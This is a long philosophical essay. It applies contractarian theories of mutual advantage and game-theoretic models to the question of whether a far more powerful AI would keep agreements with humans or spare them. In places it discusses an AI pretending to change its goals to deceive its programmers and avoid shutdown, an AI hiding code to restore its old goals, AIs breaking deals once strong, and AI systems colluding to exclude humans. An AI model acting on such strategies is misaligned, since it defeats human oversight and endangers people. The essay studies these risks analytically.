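Even if an agent benefits from being disposed to keep agreements, it may not benefit from keeping them when the time comes. Critics of Gauthier make this point with examples like the following. An eccentric offers a woman ten million dollars to press a button that will dispose her, for the next four hours, to tear out a handful of her hair whenever someone shouts "Eureka!" She presses it and goes home with the money, and her roommate finishes a jigsaw puzzle and shouts the word. It was rational for her to acquire the disposition, but tearing out her hair now seems pointless.

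Gauthier replies that an act is rational if it comes from a disposition that is rational to have, so there is no separate standard for judging the act. He defends constrained maximization as a way of making decisions by arguing that a rational agent would choose it. Someone who reconsiders each agreement when it is time to keep it is a straightforward maximizer, and gets only the offers that straightforward maximizers get. According to Sugden, Gauthier uses the choice of a disposition to express the requirement that a rational disposition should serve the agent's ends, and doesn't imagine that people literally make this choice.

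The hair example also differs from a promise because the eccentric pays the woman for pressing the button, whatever she does afterwards. In a case known as Parfit's hitchhiker, after the philosopher Derek Parfit, a driver finds someone stranded in the desert and will rescue him only if he is going to pay on reaching town. The driver can tell from the hitchhiker's face whether he will pay, so one who would refuse once safe never gets the ride. It is much easier to believe that the hitchhiker should pay than that the woman should tear out her hair, because his rescue depends on what he will do later. The hair example therefore refutes any general rule that one should act on whatever disposition it was rational to acquire, but Gauthier can still defend keeping agreements with partners who can predict whether one will keep them.

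Gauthier's theory needs more than that defence provides, because the bargain he describes is imaginary. He needs people to keep terms they would have accepted in a negotiation that never happened. If the woman had turned the eccentric down, she would have no reason to tear out her hair, even though accepting would have been rational. In "Twenty-Five On", Gauthier answers that people can't hold the negotiation, and that following its likely results makes society as much like a voluntary association as it can be. This might persuade someone who already values voluntary association, but it gives an AI that wants only paperclips no reason to care whether society resembles one.

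Capraro and Halpern (2016) offer a model that avoids the step from disposition to act. Game theorists usually treat players as opaque, so that one player's change of plan doesn't affect what the others do. Capraro and Halpern's translucent players think that a partner may detect a switch to cheating, for instance by sensing their guilt. Cooperation is then rational at the moment of choice if the chance of detection is high enough. Suppose a partner will cooperate unless she notices the switch. If non-cooperation is worth 1/3, cooperation 2/3 and undetected cheating 1, cheating is the worse option when she would notice more than half the time. If she would never notice, cheating is always the better option, so this model is no better than Gauthier's for people dealing with an unreadable AI.

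To predict whether an AI will keep an agreement, it is more important to know whether it will still be disposed to keep it when the time comes than whether philosophers would call keeping it rational. People usually can't discard their characters once they have got what they bargained for, but software might be able to. An AI that adopted constraint only to attract partners, and still judged everything by its original goals, would do best to drop the constraint as soon as its partners had done their part. The constraint would be useful to humans only if adopting it changed the AI's goals themselves.

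### Changing one's own goals to win trust

*An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Strong Orthogonality* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020) describes an artificial general intelligence (AGI) that changes its own utility function, which specifies what it is trying to achieve. The AI wants only paperclips, and its programmers are considering turning it off. It could promise to look after them, but it realises that it would break the promise once it no longer feared them, and that they probably know this. So it rewrites its goals to give equal weight to paperclips and to the programmers' wishes. Later, when it sees that people outside this group have reason to fear it, it changes the weights to a third each for paperclips, the programmers and humanity.

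Miller and colleagues argue that an AI that judges everything by its current goals can still have a reason to replace them, because other agents may respond to the goals themselves. In the story, changing only its behaviour would not save the AI, because the programmers would turn off any AI that wanted only paperclips, however well it behaved. By changing its goals, the AI survives, and it expects to make more paperclips than if it had refused.

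They identify three conditions for such a change. The AI must expect the change to further its old goals, it must care how other agents treat it, and those agents must be able to observe its goals at least partly. They conclude that an AI that quickly became the most powerful agent would probably not change its goals, because it wouldn't need to care how others treated it. An AI whose goals humans couldn't observe would also have no reason to change them for humans' sake, even if it depended on humans.

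If the change comes early enough, though, it could still protect humans once they can neither help nor harm the AI. In the story, the AI eventually becomes strong enough to turn everyone into paperclips, but by then it doesn't want to. This improves on ordinary promise-keeping because the AI needs no continuing motive to keep its word.

An AI would serve its original goals even better by only pretending to change them. The AI in the story decides against this because it thinks the programmers are too likely to catch it at its current level of intelligence, but a cleverer AI might decide otherwise. An AI could also really change its goals but hide a program that would restore the old ones years later. Miller and colleagues expect AI systems to search themselves for such programs, since an AI that cares about humanity would not want to stop caring. Potential partners would search too, and their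 doubts would reduce what the AI could gain by changing.

The ability to rewrite its goals weakens an AI's incentive to protect a reputation for honesty. If it broke a promise in public, it could win back trust by changing its goals again, so it has less to lose by cheating. But if everyone knows that an AI could make itself honest, it looks suspicious if it doesn't. Miller and colleagues compare this to a spell that compels people to tell the truth. If such a spell existed, anyone who declined to cast it before a criminal trial would seem to have something to hide.

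An AI that wanted trust would not necessarily make itself honest about everything. It might, for example, have to defend a castle that is equally likely to be strong or weak. Attackers will leave a strong castle alone and destroy a weak one, but if they are unsure they will only raid the fields. An AI that can't lie will announce that the castle is strong whenever it is, so attackers can infer from its silence that the castle is weak, and it loses the castle half the time. An AI known to be capable of lying can't convince attackers either way, so it always suffers the raid, which may be the smaller loss on average. An AI would therefore have reason to bind itself to certain promises and remain free to deceive elsewhere.

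The same technique can work against weaker parties. If two agents must agree on how to split $100 or get nothing, and one visibly changes itself so that it can't bear to accept less than $80, it will probably get $80. An AI whose goals humans can verify may make itself both a reliable partner and a very hard bargainer.

### An audience of other powerful agents

Humans may be unable to reward an AI's honesty, but other agents might. Miller and colleagues suggest that an AI that dominated the solar system could still expect to meet its equals one day, and that they might judge it by how it had treated life on Earth. Chakrabarti (2025) develops this idea in a letter to future AI systems, which revises a 2023 letter co-written with Alexander Miller. The letter gives reasons to spare humanity that an AI could accept without caring about people. Treating humans well might show alien civilisations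 that the AI was trustworthy, and even a small chance of meeting them could justify the relatively small sacrifice.

The AI might also have to worry about agents it creates. If it sends copies or subordinates to distant stars, the speed of light will limit its control over them, and their goals may drift. According to the letter, sparing humanity would help establish a norm against destroying one's creators, so the AI would have less to fear from its own creations. Other AI systems may also be hiding on Earth, and some might side with humanity.

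These arguments don't require humans to be useful, dangerous or good at detecting lies, but they do assume that the AI's treatment of humans is evidence of how it would treat the audience. An alien power that could inspect the AI directly would have better evidence. And if the aliens knew that humans couldn't enforce their agreements, a betrayal would show only that the AI breaks agreements with those who can't enforce them. That would matter a great deal to aliens who expected to be in the same position, but it might not matter at all to the AI's equals.

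Visible concern for humans could also expose an AI to blackmail. In the paperclip story, the AI comes to worry that someone could control it by threatening to kill large numbers of people, so it gives itself an intense aversion to yielding to blackmail and makes sure that potential blackmailers know. That might stop the threats, but if a blackmailer went ahead anyway, the AI would let the people die.

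Fierce competition might make trustworthiness more valuable. Miller and colleagues observe that, all else being equal, an agent would choose an ally who gives 51 per cent of her concern to not betraying friends over one who gives 50 per cent. If slightly less successful AI systems die out, each may keep raising that share until little remains of its original goals. In this scenario, the universe ends up full of agents that have adopted a little of one another's concerns, including the first AI's concern for humanity. That result depends on the first AI having cared about humanity before it met the others, because they adopt whatever it values by then. Without the earlier change, it would have valued only paperclips. Miller and colleagues say their analysis does not weaken the case for worrying about AGI.

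### Promises made by a young AI

In *AIs Won't Keep Their Promises*, an essay on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute advise against making a deal with a young AI. Humanity would let the AI grow into a superintelligence, and in return the AI would agree to spend a significant fraction of the universe's resources on a future that humans would consider wonderful. Yudkowsky and Soares expect the AI to break the deal.

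Yudkowsky and Soares don't expect a far more powerful AI to have a sense of honour. In their view, people often keep promises that no longer benefit them because a good reputation brings benefits only in the long run, and a general distaste for cheating evolved more easily than a tendency to keep promises only when reputation mattered. AI training works differently, so they doubt that it will produce the same distaste. They add that people often stop honouring agreements when one side becomes much stronger, as when European colonists broke treaties with Native American tribes that could no longer resist.

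This prediction rests on a historical analogy, and the history is mixed. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that some rulers generously rewarded foreign supporters they no longer needed. They also accept that weaker AI systems may keep deals, especially if trained to talk like honourable people. But they regard the later superintelligence as effectively a different person, who may feel no more bound by the young AI's promises than adults feel by promises they made at age four.

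Yudkowsky and Soares's other argument is closer to Gauthier's. Suppose a reckless company is two months from building a rival that would destroy both humanity and the young AI. The young AI then has every reason to want a deal, and perhaps it can even bind itself to one. Humans still can't tell whether it has done so, is lying, or is wrong about what it will become, and they can't verify any tools it offers them for checking. If they would release it anyway, it gains nothing by being honest. Yudkowsky and Soares compare humans to customers of a used-car salesman who deals fairly with mechanics but sells broken cars to everyone else.

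Suppose the young AI values a takeover at 1 and being shut down at 0, and the deal gives it 99 per cent of the value of a takeover. Under the extended version of Gauthier's condition, it does better by being honest if people are just over 1.01 times as likely to release an honest AI as a dishonest one. Almost any useful test of honesty would be enough, provided that people acted on its results.

But people would need a far better test before it made sense to act on the result. Suppose they value the promised future at 1, life without the AI at 0.9 and betrayal at 0. They should accept the deal only if they are more than 90 per cent confident that the AI will keep its word. If they initially think one such AI in ten would keep its word, honest AIs must pass the test more than 81 times as often as dishonest ones. Even if the AI has little temptation to cheat, the deal can fail because humans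 would lose so much by trusting it mistakenly.

### Cooperation that leaves humans out

Yudkowsky and Soares think two superintelligences could solve the problem. In 2014 their institute published work on programs that play the prisoner's dilemma after reading each other's source code. One program, FairBot, cooperates if and only if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate. Any two FairBots cooperate, even if their programmers wrote them in different languages. FairBot is close to a constrained maximizer whose partners are transparent instead of translucent. It shows that agents with no sense of honour can reach agreements that both will keep. But each must be able to understand the other's reasoning, and humans can't do that with a superintelligence.

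Good relations between AI systems would not necessarily benefit humans either. Voluntary cooperation has made people much richer but has done little for orangutans. Orangutans can do some things better than people, but this hasn't given them a place in the human economy, and people clear their forests while respecting one another's property. AI systems might keep every agreement among themselves and still treat humans the way people treat orangutans.

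Those who hope to fit AI systems into existing institutions reply that if there are many AI systems and none can dominate the rest, each has an interest in preserving the rules that let it trade safely. Those rules already include human property rights. An AI that helped take those rights from humans would weaken a rule that also protects it, and it might one day be the weakest member of the system.

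This gives an AI some reason for caution, particularly while its own future is uncertain. But AI systems could agree to keep faith only with those able to verify their intentions. This rule would protect even the weakest AI with that ability, and it would exclude humans. Similarly, people don't worry much that taking land from orangutans will weaken their own property rights, because everyone can see the difference between the two cases. Humans might qualify for protection by having an AI system verify the others' intentions for them, but they would first have to know that this system was honest.

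## Those whom a morality of mutual advantage leaves out

A morality of mutual advantage gives some humans no more say than orangutans have when people clear their forests. Hobbes and Gauthier, who helped develop it, both named groups whom the strong would have no reason to include. Hume, who rejected the social contract but also traced justice to its usefulness, imagined a whole rational species in that position. His description would fit humanity if an AI became strong enough.

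### Hobbes on equality and irresistible power

Hobbes's case for making peace in *Leviathan* starts from the premise that people are too nearly equal for anyone to claim a benefit that others can't claim as well. Physically, "the weakest has strength enough to kill the strongest", whether by a secret plot or by joining with others in the same danger. He thinks minds are even more equal, because prudence comes from experience, and people who attend equally to something for the same time gain equal experience of it. Equal ability gives everyone equal hope of getting what he wants, so two people who want the same thing become enemies, and each has reason to strike first. Hobbes's remedy is for each to give up his right to all things if the others will too.

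This equality might not hold between humans and an AI. A plot against a strong man works because he has one body and can't watch everyone. An AI that monitored people's communications and kept copies of itself in many places would have neither weakness. If its copies pooled what they learned, it could also gain far more experience in a year than a person can. Humans would give up nothing useful by laying down their right to attack it, so the AI would have no reason to give up anything in return.

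Hobbes considered what would follow from such an imbalance. In chapter 31 of *Leviathan*, he asks what gives God the right to rule people and make them suffer. He derives the right from God's irresistible power, not from gratitude people owe God for creating them. By nature, he argues, everyone had a right to rule everyone else, and people gave it up only because nobody could enforce it. If there had been "any man of Power Irresistible", that man would have had no reason to give it up, and could have ruled the others at his own discretion. Hobbes finds the same lesson in the Book of Job. Job's friends assume that he is suffering because he has sinned, but God declares him innocent and justifies the suffering by citing his own power.

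Hobbes extends the argument to a man, so it doesn't depend on God's goodness and would apply equally to a machine. It also gives little reason to expect an AI to be grateful to its makers. Hobbes includes gratitude among his laws of nature, but those laws tell people how to preserve themselves by living in peace, and an irresistible agent would be safe without them.

On Hobbes's account, the humans would still do no wrong by fighting back, though the AI would also do no wrong by crushing them. He defines the right of nature as a liberty to use one's own power to preserve oneself, and the weak have this liberty as much as the strong.

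Eggers (2017), in *Applied ethics*, collects Hobbes's remarks about weak parties. Hobbes lets the sovereign decide whether a severely deformed newborn counts as human, and he allows a mother in the state of nature to feed her baby or abandon it. He also observes that a lion or a bear may be stronger than one person, but people acting together are stronger than any beast. Humans could end up in a position like the lion's, able to damage a single machine but weaker than many machines working together.

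### Hume's weaker creatures

In *Of Justice*, a section of his *Enquiry concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), Hume argues that justice exists only because it is useful. He tests the claim by changing the circumstances. If nature supplied everything in abundance, nobody would have thought of property. After a shipwreck, people are allowed to grab whatever will save them, no matter who owns it.

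Hume imagines a species living among humans that is rational but so weak in body and mind that it could never resist them or make them feel its resentment. The laws of humanity would require people to treat these creatures gently, but people would owe them nothing as a matter of justice. The creatures would keep their possessions only as long as people let them. Hume would not call this relationship a society, because it would consist of "absolute command on the one side, and servile obedience on the other".

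The creatures can reason and may be useful, since servants who obey presumably do some work. Neither fact gives them a claim of justice, because they can't refuse. Contractarians usually require that the weak be able to benefit the strong, but this ability gives the weak something to bargain with only if the strong can't simply take the benefit. People who run an AI's power stations can bargain for as long as they can walk out. If the AI could frighten or trick them into staying, it could use their work without bargaining for it.

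The creatures are left with "gentle usage", which depends on compassion. Hume compares their situation with that of animals, and then with two human cases. One is the European treatment of American Indians. Hume believed that Europeans were greatly superior to the Indians, and that this tempted them to see the Indians as being in the creatures' position and led them to throw off the restraints of humanity as well as justice. So compassion failed when one group of people thought itself far superior to another, and an AI might have no compassion at all.

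In Hume's other case, men together are strong enough to keep women in subjection, but women usually break up the alliance through charm and persuasion, and so gain a share of the rights. Humans might likewise protect themselves by dividing powerful AI systems against one another. That would require at least one system to want something humans could offer, or to be open to their persuasion.

Hume also describes justice spreading from families to whole societies, and then to relations between societies, as people find it useful to deal with a wider circle. By the same reasoning, justice could stop covering some people if they stopped being useful.

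### Gauthier's exclusions

In a sentence that Eggers quotes from *Morals by agreement*, Gauthier writes that animals, the unborn and people born with severe disabilities "fall beyond the pale of a morality tied to mutuality". He seems to assume that children can be included somehow. The German contractarian Peter Stemmer goes further. He concludes that his own theory does not protect animals, severely disabled people or future generations, and protects children only up to a point.

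Eggers thinks it is a mistake to explain these exclusions by saying that such beings can't make agreements. The agreement is hypothetical, so one can ask what a being would accept if it were able to negotiate. Stemmer instead gives three conditions for membership. A being must have interests, power, and enough reason to control its behaviour and keep its side of a deal.

Eggers argues that power is the most important condition. Reason matters because a being that can't control its conduct can't offer others reliable conduct. The parties' interests don't have to be the same. Two neighbours can trade cherries for pears because their tastes differ. But each party must be able to do something that the others fear or want.

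Humans facing a very powerful AI would be in a stranger position than anyone on Gauthier's list, because they would lack only power. They would have interests and could negotiate, sign an agreement and keep it, but on Eggers's analysis their lack of power would be enough to leave them out.

### Big and Little

Critics of Gauthier illustrate the problem with a case about two men, Big and Little. Each can create one happy day for himself or two for the other. Big can also get three happy days for himself by burning Little alive, and he cares about nobody else.

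| What happens | Big's happy days | Little's happy days |
|---|---|---|
| Each looks after himself | 1 | 1 |
| Each helps the other | 2 | 2 |
| Little helps and Big cheats | 3 | 0 |
| Big burns Little | 3 | none, and he dies |

Gauthier can explain why Big shouldn't cheat, since a known cheat gets no help and ends up with one day instead of two. This doesn't explain why Big shouldn't burn Little for fuel, because Big can do that without Little's trust or consent. The Lockean proviso forbids Big to gain by making Little worse off, but Gauthier's reason for respecting it is that it wins willing partners, and Little is worth more to Big as fuel than as a partner. Gauthier therefore has no grounds for calling Big irrational, and his theory gives him no other way to condemn the act.

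The less Little can contribute, the less Big has to gain from burning him before Big will do it. If the two can only exchange help for help, and Little's help is worth 1.1 days to Big, Big will burn him for a gain of 1.2 days.

Little might save himself by asking for less. Suppose his help is again worth two days and both men can divide their efforts. If burning Little would give Big 2.5 days, Little can offer his full help in return for half of Big's effort. Big then gets 2.5 days and Little gets one, the same as he would have alone. If burning him is worth more than that, any deal that keeps Little alive leaves him worse off than if Big didn't exist. At three days, Little has to serve Big for nothing, and even then Big is indifferent between keeping him and burning him.

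These figures cover a single round. If Big and Little expect to meet again, burning Little gives Big three days in the first round but only one in each later round, while cooperation gives him two every time. Cooperation catches up in the second round and is ahead from the third. Little is therefore safer if he will be useful for a long time and burning him brings only a one-time gain. But if Big wants the ground Little lives on, and that ground would give him three days in every round, cooperation would never catch up.

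An advanced AI might be to humans as Big is to Little. It would probably have no use for burning anyone, but it could use the land and energy that keep people alive for almost any goal, and for a very long time. Greater intelligence wouldn't correct this, because Big's reasoning contains no error.

The case also shows that standing in this theory depends on whom one is dealing with. A third man no stronger than Little might find him well worth cooperating with. Humans could likewise have full standing with one another and with AI systems of modest power, but none with a much stronger system.

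### Protection by those who care

Contractarians and their sympathisers have tried several ways to include disabled people, children and animals. One is to rely on stronger people's affection for them. According to Eggers, the philosopher G. R. Grice argued in 1967 that children under ten have too little bargaining power to acquire fundamental rights of their own, but that adults who care about them will agree on rules to protect them.

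Stemmer replies that an agreement can protect only the interests that everyone shares, and not everyone cares about children. Eggers answers that a minority who do care can offer the others something else in return for a rule protecting children. He thinks this would fail only under quite artificial conditions. The people who don't care about children would have to want nothing beyond what everyone wants, everyone would have to want those things equally strongly, and the people who don't care would have to be so numerous that the others couldn't do without them.

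Among humans, a morality of mutual advantage can protect the weak because the people who love them are often strong enough that others need their cooperation. If one AI dominated everyone, those who loved humans would mostly be other humans, who would be just as weak. Humans would be better off if there were several powerful AI systems and one of them cared about people, because it could make their safety a condition of its dealings with the rest. Suppose it values their survival at 5 units, and a rival would gain 3 by taking their land. It can offer the rival something worth 4 to leave them alone, and both systems benefit. If the land is worth 8 to the rival, a deal would require giving up more than the humans' survival is worth to the system protecting them. Humans protected in this way would be at risk whenever someone found a more valuable use for the land.

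In *Contractualism and Animals*, a chapter about Rawls's and Scanlon's theories, Peter Carruthers examines how weak someone's moral protection is if it depends only on other people's feelings. He imagines an astronaut, Astrid, who has left Earth forever with her grandfather. He becomes senile, and Astrid starts using him as a dartboard out of boredom. If only other people's feelings protect him, she does nothing wrong, because nobody else will ever find out.

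Carruthers adds that this kind of protection covers a person the same way it covers a much-loved car. If someone's Mercedes blocks the entrance to a mine, a man trapped in the mine may destroy the car to avoid a five-day wait. Nobody would accept treating a child that way. An AI system that cared about humans might be able to protect them from minor harms in the same way, but it couldn't object to what another system managed to hide, and the other system might have aims it considered more important than avoiding a five-day wait.

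The strong party might also want something from the weak that it can't take by force. Eggers gives the example of a horse that treats people well when they treat it well, so both horse and owner have reason to continue. Affection and gratitude are benefits of this kind. But plenty of people don't care about a particular child's affection, and an AI might not care about anyone's. If its designers gave it a wish for human affection, they would have to make sure it wanted the affection itself, because an AI that only wanted people to report affection could threaten or manipulate them into it.

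Shane Courtland tries to protect the weak without assuming that the strong care about them. He argues that strong people need reliable partners and will shut out anyone cruel to weaker beings. Few people would let a man they had just seen tormenting a cat look after their children. Eggers points out that they might still do business with him, and doubts the evidence that people who are violent to animals tend to be violent to humans, because it comes from societies that already condemn cruelty. Courtland would have to show that the link holds among people who had never learned to restrain themselves towards the weak. The link is even less clear among AI systems, which needn't share the human psychology that connects the two kinds of violence.

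### Insurance against becoming weak

Another proposal starts from the fact that strong people can become weak. Carruthers considers a rational person who knows that she may become senile or suffer a brain injury. She can reject rules that would then take away her rights, and so can everyone else. Once the rules protect people who have lost their abilities, it would seem intolerable to deny the same protection to people who never had them.

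Carruthers thinks the argument fails. Some people say they would rather be killed quickly than live on in that condition. He also doubts that a person survives the loss of her memories, beliefs and character, so her self-interest may not extend to the senile person who comes after her. A strict contractarian has a further problem including people born without the abilities, because a healthy adult can want insurance against a future accident but already knows that she wasn't born severely disabled.

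The insurance argument depends on the risk of becoming weak, which every human faces and few can predict. An AI might not age and could keep backups of itself, so its greater risk would be that a newer system overtakes it. That gives it some reason to support a rule that the strong should spare those they overtake, and humans would be the first to benefit. Chakrabarti's letter to future AI systems appeals to a similar hope.

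Whether self-interest gives the AI reason to follow a rule of sparing weaker agents depends on how much its example would influence a successor. Suppose the AI sees a 5 per cent chance that a successor will overtake it, values its own survival at 100 units, and would have to give up 2 units to spare humanity. If its example makes the successor 50 percentage points more likely to spare it, the expected gain is 2.5 units, so the AI should spare humanity. If the example adds only 10 points, the expected gain is half a unit, so it shouldn't. The successor might also follow a narrower rule, sparing older AI systems because they are still useful and treating humans as a separate case.

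### Changing partners and growing trust

In *Justice as Mutual Advantage and the Vulnerable* (2011), Peter Vanderschraaf argues that a morality of mutual advantage need not restrict its benefits to people who contribute. People who deal with one another repeatedly, with changing partners, could follow a convention of helping anyone in need, including those who can never help in return, and withdraw their help from anyone who breaks it. Because other people punish violations, the vulnerable don't have to retaliate themselves.

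A simplified calculation shows how such a convention could sustain itself. Suppose a person loses 1 unit by helping someone and gains 3 by being helped. In each round, an able person is equally likely to need help or to have to give it, so he gains an average of 1 unit a round by following the convention. If he turns away a vulnerable person, he saves 1 unit now but loses an average of 1 in every later round. He does better by helping as long as there is always more than an even chance of another round.

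Self-interest doesn't guarantee that people will settle on this convention, though. If a fifth of those who need help can never give any, then under a convention that leaves them out, each helper gives a fifth less help and his average gain rises from 1 unit to 1.1. That convention could also sustain itself, so Vanderschraaf's approach shows that including the vulnerable is compatible with mutual advantage, but not that mutual advantage requires it.

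A person has reason to follow the convention because he will need other people's help. An AI that never needed help would lose half a unit a round on average and get nothing back, so the threat of exclusion would give it no reason to comply. Several AI systems that depended on one another could adopt the generous convention and treat humans as permanent recipients. But they would have to know when one of them had secretly refused to help humans, and they would all be slightly better off under the convention that left humans out.

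*Justice through Trust* (2005), by Anita Silvers and Leslie Pickering Francis, describes a social contract that develops from trust instead of a bargain. Someone who could never bargain as an equal can still trust others and join relationships that depend on trust. This fits human life well, because people spend their childhoods relying on others before they can offer much in return, and those who see their society abandon its dependent members may wonder whether it will abandon them next.

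An AI has reason to build such relationships while people control things it wants, such as access to computers and money. But an AI that planned to betray people could spend years earning their trust, and it would have little use for that trust once it no longer needed their permission for anything. An AI that had come to value the relationship itself would still have reason to keep it, but human safety would then depend on the AI's values rather than on any advantage it got from people.

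### Accepting unequal standing

A contractarian could also accept that the weak have lower standing and try to secure them something less than full rights. Carruthers considers a scheme in which rights increase with a being's capacity for rational agency, and rejects it for humans. No sharp line separates a baby from an adult, or an old person who is slowing down from one who is severely senile. Most people are not very theoretical, he argues, so a rule that allowed them to withhold rights from some humans would encourage them to exclude more and more people. Rational agents would therefore give all humans the same basic rights, but they could safely exclude animals because the boundary between humans and other animals is clear.

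Carruthers also argues that social stability requires giving children moral standing, because people care so intensely about their children that many would find it psychologically impossible to live by a rule that denied it. Some societies have practised infanticide and remained stable, but he replies that they relied on long-standing custom and often on religion, neither of which can settle moral questions in a society that debates them freely.

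Both arguments show why it is dangerous for people to rank one another, but they would give an AI little reason not to rank humans below itself. The boundary between humans and AI systems would probably be as clear as the one between humans and animals, and an AI could presumably follow a complicated rule without gradually extending it to other AI systems. It would also have no human children.

Even with lower standing, humans might live reasonably well, as some animals do in a well-run reserve, if a powerful AI gave them only what Hume called "gentle usage." But if their standing depended on what they contributed, they would lose it once they had nothing to contribute. They would keep some standing, however weak they became, if it depended instead on their capacity to reason, but that justification is not based on mutual advantage.

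### Whether harshness counts against the theory

Gauthier and Stemmer don't think these exclusions refute contractarianism, since nothing guaranteed that the constraints self-interested agents have reason to accept would match the morality people learn as children. Contractarians can add that their theory doesn't stop anyone from being kind. Someone who loves a disabled child has a good reason to look after her, but it would be dishonest to claim that a person who loves nobody has the same reason.

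Eggers thinks this reply gives up too much. He attributes the harsh results to the added assumption that the parties take no interest in one another, which contractarians make so that their conclusions will persuade even people who doubt that altruism exists. But people with wider concerns might not agree on the same principles as selfish people. Gauthier acknowledged in 1988 that his approach could allow for concern about others. Eggers admits that without this assumption contractarians would find it much harder to say what the parties would agree to, because that would depend on how many people cared about whom.

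His criticism is persuasive about humans, because most of them care about somebody. It is less helpful with an AI, which might actually take no interest in human interests, as Gauthier assumed of the parties for the sake of argument. The harshness of contractarianism makes it more useful as a forecast of how such an agent would behave.

Morality as mutual advantage invites more suspicion as a moral theory. *Why Not Noah's Ark?* notes how readily people invent justifications for cruelty, from biblical doctrines to "scientific" racism, and then criticises the theory for its treatment of animals. The theory says the strong owe nothing to those they can safely exploit, which is convenient for the strong. That is a reason to examine its premises carefully, although it doesn't show that they are false.

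In *Justice as Reciprocity versus Subject-Centered Justice* (1990), Allen Buchanan rejects one of those premises, that people have claims of justice only if they can contribute to what cooperation produces. He argues that this ability depends partly on how a society organises its cooperation. Someone who has great difficulty reading can contribute fully in a farming village but may struggle in an economy that runs on written documents. The choice between such arrangements affects who can contribute, so people who might lose that ability seem to have a claim to be considered in it.

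This objection is especially strong when an AI runs the economy. The AI might design factories that leave no work for humans and then point out that humans contribute nothing. A contractarian who measures their contribution after the factories are built will agree. On Buchanan's view, the design of the factories was already a question of justice, and the humans should have had a say in it.

Martha Nussbaum objects to basing standing on contribution, even when nobody has set out to exclude anyone. Reviewing Eva Kittay's *Love's Labor* in The New York Review of Books, she describes Kittay's daughter Sesha, who needs care from both her parents, a full-time caregiver and extra helpers when she is ill. Kittay argues that this need for care exposes serious faults in the leading theories of justice. In *Frontiers of Justice* (2006), Nussbaum traces one fault to the way contract theories combine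 the question of who chooses the principles with the question of whom the principles are for. If people choose principles for themselves, anyone who can't take part as an equal becomes an afterthought. Nussbaum bases claims of justice on the dignity of beings who have needs as well as abilities, so, in her view, someone like Sesha has such claims whatever she produces.

A morality based on reciprocity can also be right for the wrong reason. Suppose a man beats up a homeless person one night for fun. If Gauthier condemns this, he must ultimately say that the attacker misjudged how best to serve his own interests. Most people would say the attack was wrong because of what it did to the victim. An AI that spared humans only because they were useful would also leave out this kind of reason, even if it never harmed anyone.

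Buchanan and Nussbaum are arguing about who has moral standing. On their view, Big wrongs Little whether or not anyone could talk him out of it. Contractarians will ask why an AI that cares nothing for human dignity should be moved by these arguments, but that is a question about compliance.

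## Models of trade and conflict between humans and a far stronger AI

An AI that cared nothing for human dignity might still treat people tolerably if it benefited from doing so. Several recent papers use game theory to work out when it would. Thompson (2025), in *Some economics of artificial super intelligence*, argues that a superintelligence with no concern for people would usually stop short of ruining them. Mohseni (2026), in the preprint *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry*, argues that an AI's self-interest protects people only while it needs them or has reason to fear them. Most of the disagreement is about whether the AI will keep needing what humans make.

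### Sanctions and rival AIs

Thompson, an economist at the University of Mississippi, imagines a superintelligence that wants to make paperclips and gives no weight to human welfare. Paperclips require zinc, which humans own, so the AI must buy it or steal it. Thompson starts with a case in which humans can punish theft, then removes their protections one at a time.

Punishment might mean a fine, or a cap on the AI's electricity and computing. The AI would most like to steal zinc unpunished, but it would rather buy zinc than steal it and be punished. So it buys if it expects humans to respond to a theft by recovering the zinc and punishing the AI. They will respond only if they would lose less by doing so than by letting the theft go. If they would lose 5 units by letting it go and 3 by responding, the threat is believable and the AI buys. If they would lose 8 by responding, they would let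 the theft go, and the AI, which can work this out, steals.

In the next case, no government can punish the AI, but equally strong rivals operate nearby, and people can respond to theft by moving some of their zinc production to a rival's territory. The AI now has a choice between stealing everything at once and "skimming", which means taking little enough that people stay. Suppose theft brings it 10 units in the first year and, because people leave, 2 in every later year, while skimming brings 6 every year. By skimming, the AI gives up 4 units now and gains 4 in each later year. That is worthwhile if it values next year at least half as much as this one. In general, the AI skims if

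w(S − s) ≥ S − T

where S is the first year's haul from theft, s is what it gets in each later year, T is what it gets each year from skimming, and w is the weight it gives next year relative to this one.

People gain by fleeing to a rival AI only if it takes less than the AI they are escaping. Thompson suggests that the rival might want less zinc or be more benevolent. If the AIs agreed among themselves how much to take, people would gain nothing by fleeing. They would also have to leave behind anything they can't move, such as a zinc mine.

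### A patient monopolist and a sale on credit

Thompson then supposes that people have nowhere to go, because the AIs collude or one dominates the rest. He draws on the economist Mancur Olson, who argued that a ruler securely in power benefits from his subjects' prosperity because he can take more when they produce more. If the AI takes everything this year, people have little reason to produce next year, whereas a tax leaves them enough to keep working. The same inequality applies, with T now standing for the yearly tax.

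Thompson expects such an AI to be patient, because software with backups has no natural lifespan and most of its existence lies in the future. It might bind itself to a fixed tax schedule, or promise due process before seizing anything, if this encouraged people to produce more. He acknowledges that the same reasoning applies to slavery. A patient owner would give enslaved people food, medicine and schooling whenever these raised their output enough. His standard for avoiding catastrophe therefore allows some arrangements that most people would call catastrophic.

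His last case removes the AI's long-term stake. Perhaps many AIs have shaky claims to the same people, and each expects only one chance to take from them. Thompson adapts a study by the economist Peter Leeson of banditry in late precolonial west central Africa. If people produce a large surplus, the AI will steal it, so they produce only what they need to live on, which is barely worth stealing. An AI that wants zinc then has to pay in advance and wait for delivery. It will do so if

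w ≥ I/E

where E is what the zinc is worth to it on delivery, I is what it would gain by ignoring humans and getting on with something else, and w is again its patience. If E is 5 and I is 4, the AI buys on credit as long as it values a later unit at 0.8 or more of a present one.

The payoffs in Thompson's model don't quite support his claim that people fare worse with each step. People who sell on credit get the full benefit of trade, which is more than they get when the AI taxes them, but only because the model gives the AI no way to make them work. Hume's weaker creatures had no claim of justice because they couldn't refuse, and an AI strong enough to enslave people in the monopoly case could presumably make them produce zinc in the credit case too.

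Thompson concludes that the worst outcome, in which the AI takes everything, happens only if humans can't impose credible sanctions, they have nowhere to flee, and the AI is short-sighted.

That conclusion depends on T being larger than s, so that taxing people brings the AI more each year than it would get after ruining them. Suppose instead that the AI can either collect a tax of 6 units a year or seize the mine and run it with its own machines, which would bring in 10 units now and 7 a year afterward. The inequality would then require w to be at least 4/3, but w can't be more than 1. Patience no longer helps people, because the more the AI cares about the future, the more it gains by replacing them early. Patience also fails to support trade on credit if the AI can do better without human zinc than with it. In that case I is greater than E, and no amount of patience will make the AI pay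 in advance.

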